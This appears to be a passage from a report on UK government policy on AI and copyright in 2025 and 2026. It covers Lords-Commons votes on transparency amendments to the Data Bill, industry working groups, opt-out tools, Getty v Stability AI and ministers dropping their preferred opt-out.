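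Kyle then took over the correspondence and replied to the three committee chairs in DSIT's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), dated 19 June. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, he wrote of "our haste to reassure MPs and peers" and proposed that DSIT run the group with help from ministers in both departments. He said the group would complement the select committees' work and asked the chairs to suggest members.

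The industry groups first met on 16 July. A UK government press release called this the formal launch of "expert working groups", but DSIT listed it as the first of three plenary sessions, which Kyle hosted with Nandy. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia attended alongside the News Media Association, the Guardian, UK Music, Sony Music and the songwriters' body, the Ivors Academy. Google and Microsoft came to the second session a week later, with the Society of Authors, Equity and News UK.

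Neither department listed the sessions under Bryant's name, though he could have attended without hosting. DSIT listed him at another roundtable on 16 July, about how the government might help businesses trade data. His meeting most closely related to copyright that month was with the company 8Dex, about the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material. The last meetings DCMS listed for him as a culture minister were on 4 September, and he moved to the trade department in that month's reshuffle. The third session took place on 16 September, with Liz Kendall in Kyle's place.

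The groups had met twice by the time Bryant left, and the government had not yet announced any results. On 16 October Nandy told MPs that there had been progress and that she could give details shortly, according to Westminster Brief. Ministers were still setting up the parliamentary group, four months after Bryant had apologised for how they had announced it. The government scheduled separate sessions, chaired by officials, on the two subjects he had named in June, with technical tools on 25 November and transparency on 2 December.

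## The points in dispute and how they came out

### A transparency duty in the Data Bill

Peers voted five times in 2025 to add some form of the Kidron amendments to the Data Bill, and MPs removed them each time. After the first Lords vote, in January, the government removed them at the Bill's committee stage in the Commons. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried to restore them in May and lost, according to DecisionMarketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. Soon afterwards the Bill began passing back and forth between the two Houses, a stage known as ping-pong. The counts for the main votes come from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025), Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025) and TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025).

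| Date, 2025 | House | Vote | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | 145 to 126 | Adds Kidron's first amendments | UK Parliament |
| 12 May | Lords | 272 to 125 | Makes ministers write transparency regulations | UK Parliament |
| 14 May | Commons | 297 to 168 | Rejects this | Beyond the Vote |
| 19 May | Lords | 289 to 118 | Adds a revised version with a deadline | UK Parliament |
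| 22 May | Commons | 195 to 124 | Rejects this | Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Lords | 242 to 116 | Asks for a ministerial statement and a draft Bill | UK Parliament |
| 3 June | Commons | 317 to 185 | Rejects this | Beyond the Vote |
| 4 June | Lords | 221 to 116 | Insists on the statement and draft Bill | Church in Parliament |
| 10 June | Commons | 303 to 189 | Rejects them again and offers more reports | TheyWorkForYou |

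The text of 19 May would have required any company offering an AI model to a significant number of UK users to tell copyright owners which of their works it had used and how it had got them. Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies. In June Kidron asked only for a statement on the scale of copyright infringement and a draft Bill on transparency.

MPs rejected the first May version by invoking financial privilege, a rule that lets the Commons overrule the Lords on any proposal with cost implications. Engadget's *UK Parliament opts not to hold AI companies accountable over copyright material* reported that the amendment's opponents had cited the cost of a possible regulator. On 22 May the Deputy Speaker told MPs that the second version also engaged financial privilege, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers had to rely on their other arguments by 10 June, when only the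 statement and draft Bill were at issue and the chair announced that nothing in the Lords' message engaged financial privilege, as Westminster Brief records.

Bryant's main argument was that Parliament should legislate "in the round". On 3 June he asked MPs what would happen if they passed a transparency duty and companies refused to comply. He said the duty would not make "the blindest bit of difference" without enforcement, which might need a new offence. He also wanted to settle related questions at the same time, including who, if anyone, should own the copyright in material made by AI.

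This was a fair criticism of the version of 19 May, under which ministers could have left enforcement out of the regulations. Kidron's June version dealt with it by requiring the draft Bill to provide for enforcement, but Bryant objected to that too. He told MPs that one session of Parliament could not bind a later one, and that he knew of no Bill that had ever required a future Bill and specified its contents. Dinenage told him that he was "dancing on the head of a pin". A recent example did exist in section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which gave ministers six months to publish a draft Bill on environmental principles and listed what it had to contain, including a public body with enforcement powers.

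Polly Billington, a Labour MP, said that if ministers were giving themselves the power to report, they should also give themselves the power to act later. She reminded Bryant of the "Napster clause" in the Digital Economy Bill of 2010, which was meant to let the government step in if downloading began to hollow out the music industry. Bryant replied that MPs cannot amend regulations, only accept or reject them. He then spent part of a weekend reading the 2010 debates, and on 10 June he told the Commons that most of that Act had proved so controversial that the next government never implemented it. That history supported his case for taking time, but it did not address Billington's proposal that ministers hold a power in reserve.

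Critics said AI companies were still scraping creative work from the internet. Whittingdale told MPs on 22 May that the companies were ignoring robots.txt and that more working parties would mean waiting another few years for a law. Bryant had argued on 14 May that the amendment would have no effect for many months either, and in June he suggested that a draft Bill might cause delays.

Later events have weakened Bryant's case on timing. The text of 19 May would have required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament within six months of publishing their report on AI and copyright. They published the report on 18 March 2026, so the regulations would have been due by 18 September. In late August the government was still considering whether to have a transparency duty at all.

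Bryant also warned that peers were endangering the Bill and Britain's "data adequacy" with the European Union, which lets personal data move freely from the EU to the UK. He said the EU would renew it only once British law was settled. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that the delay had begun to cause some concern in Europe and that the European Commission had granted an extension. But the danger to the Bill had largely passed by 10 June, when Bryant made this argument forcefully. In the same speech he quoted Kidron's promise to accept whatever the Commons decided and not to press her case again.

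The Lords gave way on 11 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, who had taken up the cause, withdrew his amendments during the debate, according to DecisionMarketing's *Four years in the making, UK data reforms are passed*. The Bill became law on 19 June.

Kidron's supporters got government reports instead of the transparency duty they wanted. Ministers had already agreed to assess the economic effects of the consultation's options, and to report within 12 months on transparency, technical solutions, licensing and access to data. In June they shortened the deadline to nine months, promised Parliament a progress statement within six, and added enforcement and models trained overseas to the subjects to be covered. They did not commit to draft legislation on transparency, although the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that they had.

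The government met both deadlines. Kendall made the progress statement on 15 December 2025, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and published the report and the UK government impact assessment in March 2026. Bryant's wish to consider everything together produced some results, including a proposal to end copyright protection for works created solely by AI. But ministers became less definite about transparency. In January 2026 Nandy told peers that the government had promised to legislate and had not yet heard a reason not to, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). Two months later, in the UK government report, ministers proposed to work with industry on "best practice", which would inform "any future potential legislation".

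### A technical solution

Bryant had spoken of what Britain could achieve if it built a technical solution within 12 to 18 months, which was more a hope than a forecast. That period ended on 23 October 2026. Ten days earlier, Dinenage was still asking when the government would publish its review of the tools creators could use to control their work online.

Bryant reasoned that people clever enough to develop AI should be able to build a simple way for copyright owners to assert their rights. On 7 May 2025 he told MPs that some people were now developing AI on their laptops, and that a solution surely "cannot be impossible", according to Parallel Parliament. A week later he said that whoever came up with one might earn "a decent penny".

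Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, doubted that the large technology platforms had the right incentives to develop a reservation tool. Bryant's optimism underestimated her objection, because such a tool is useful only if the companies training the models obey it. Samantha Niblett, another Labour MP, asked what else ministers would do to protect creators if no credible tool was in sight. Bryant said this was why they had to consider the whole subject together, but he did not name a measure.

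In January 2026 Oliver Ilott, DSIT's interim director general for AI, illustrated the difficulty of applying an opt-out to the Lords committee with the example of a blogger who quotes a novel in a review. The blog's underlying data does not mark the quoted passage as the novelist's, so a developer cannot easily tell that the novelist's opt-out applies to it. Members of the working groups wanted to combine descriptive data attached to a file, hidden watermarks, and "neural fingerprinting", which identifies a work from its content. Nandy said there were significant gaps in the tools, and that the government did not have "a workable opt-out proposal on the table".

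Google had told the committee earlier that afternoon that the existing opt-out system worked effectively, while others had said that crawlers ignored robots.txt. The government said in the March report that the tools were developing rapidly but did not yet meet all copyright owners' needs, and that getting companies to adopt and comply with them was still a problem.

Ilott also described a problem that better software would not fix. If opting out became extremely easy, he said, everyone might withdraw their work, and developers would not get the training material the exception was meant to provide. When Bryant assured creators that an easy enough opt-out might look like opting in, he was therefore also giving developers a reason to think the exception was hardly worth having.

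Bryant kept one promise on this subject. In the debate on the UK government statement, he had assured MPs that ministers would not go ahead with the opt-out without checking that rights reservation worked. They checked and did not go ahead. They also gave up some of his ambition, as Nandy told peers that finding technical solutions was the industry's job.

### Whether the law was clear, and who could enforce it

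When Bryant denied in May 2025 that there was any legal uncertainty, Whittingdale replied that the ministers' foreword to the consultation suggested there was, and that the government had consistently given this uncertainty as a reason for consulting.

The government's suggestions that the law was uncertain may have done some harm to the licensing market. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, said in January 2026 that witnesses had described "something of a chilling effect" from them. That is plausible, since a company has less reason to buy a licence if ministers imply that it may not need one.

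*Getty Images v Stability AI* was the best available test of both the law and its enforcement. The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025, two months after Bryant left the post, and Getty lost most of its case.

Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK. The judge therefore never decided whether a company that trains a model in Britain without a licence infringes copyright. The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns people who import or distribute infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty argued that making the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge rejected this because the model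 did not contain copies of Getty's photographs.

On 16 December Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The judge who granted it thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons warned that the appeal would not settle every British question about AI and copyright. The appeal cannot settle whether training infringes copyright, because Getty had abandoned that claim.

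The case gives some support to both of Bryant's positions. He was right in 2025 that the basic rule on copying was clear, and right in December 2024 that people disputed how it applied to AI. They still dispute this where a company has trained a model abroad and sells it in the UK.

Training abroad is a problem for the campaigners too. Under Kidron's transparency duty, an illustrator could have learned that a company had trained on her drawings. But if the company had copied them in the United States, she would still have had no claim in a British court for that copying. She could have used the information to bargain for a licence or to sue in America. In January, Kidron had tried to close this gap with amendments applying UK copyright law to companies based abroad. In March 2026 ministers proposed only to keep monitoring what other countries did about models trained abroad.

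Anneliese Midgley asked Bryant on 3 June whether he would let theft like this continue in retail or farming. He agreed that enforcement mattered but left it to the courts and, in some criminal cases, to prosecutors. In the Getty case, even a large picture agency could not get a ruling on AI training, so this approach offered little to a freelance photographer.

Nandy later accepted that relying on the courts "inevitably disadvantages the smaller players". She hoped the Creative Content Exchange would help them, and officials were about to start a 12-month pilot. The March report promised further work on the barriers to enforcement.

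### Whether an opt-out could serve creators

Only 3% of respondents to the consultation backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online survey. The responses were not a representative sample. Most came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many people used template letters or survey answers from campaigning organisations.

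Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with Bryant's idea of a "win-win". The responses may have covered as wide a range of subjects as he had claimed, but they were heavily against the opt-out. Kendall told the Lords committee that AI companies large and small had also disliked it, and that the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology firms, had said it would not work for small companies.

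Nandy told the same hearing that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model". Kyle had expressed similar regret the previous May, but Nandy went further and conceded that the opt-out had problems which ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" before they consulted. Creators had described several of these problems at the time.

On 18 March 2026 Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". In a report published that day, ministers cited strong feeling in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the speed of change in AI. They were also unsure whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, which weakened the main remaining argument for the opt-out. The report also found that the licensing market was still growing, as Make It Fair had argued it could under existing law, but companies had published too little about their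 deals for anyone to judge how much creators gained.

Paul Fleming, general secretary of the actors' union Equity, welcomed the announcement and called it a "pause", according to Screen Daily. The term was accurate, since ministers had declined in January when the committee's chair asked them to follow Australia and rule out a broad exception. The announcement didn't help AI developers either, many of whom had told the government that an exception would support innovation. TechUK's smaller members were no closer to getting the data they needed.

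Bryant made none of these decisions. He had been trade minister for six months when Kendall withdrew the preference for an opt-out, and she and Nandy explained the change to Parliament.

### The position in late 2026

In the summer of 2026 the campaigners' main request from the previous year was still before the government. In *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan petitioned Parliament for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond.

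The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replied on 27 August. Officials wrote that they were considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. This work would inform "whether there is an appropriate role for government", including a transparency duty of the kind Phelan wanted. The position was weaker than Bryant's in June 2025, when he told MPs that transparency was "absolutely key", and Nandy's in January, when she spoke of a commitment to legislate.

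In a Culture, Media and Sport Committee letter dated 13 October, Dinenage first asked Ian Murray, by then the minister for creative industries, which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when ministers would open the consultation they had planned for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of people's faces and voices. Her other questions were whether they still expected an interim report that autumn on labelling AI-generated content, and what they were doing to help smaller creators license their work collectively. She requested answers by 30 October.
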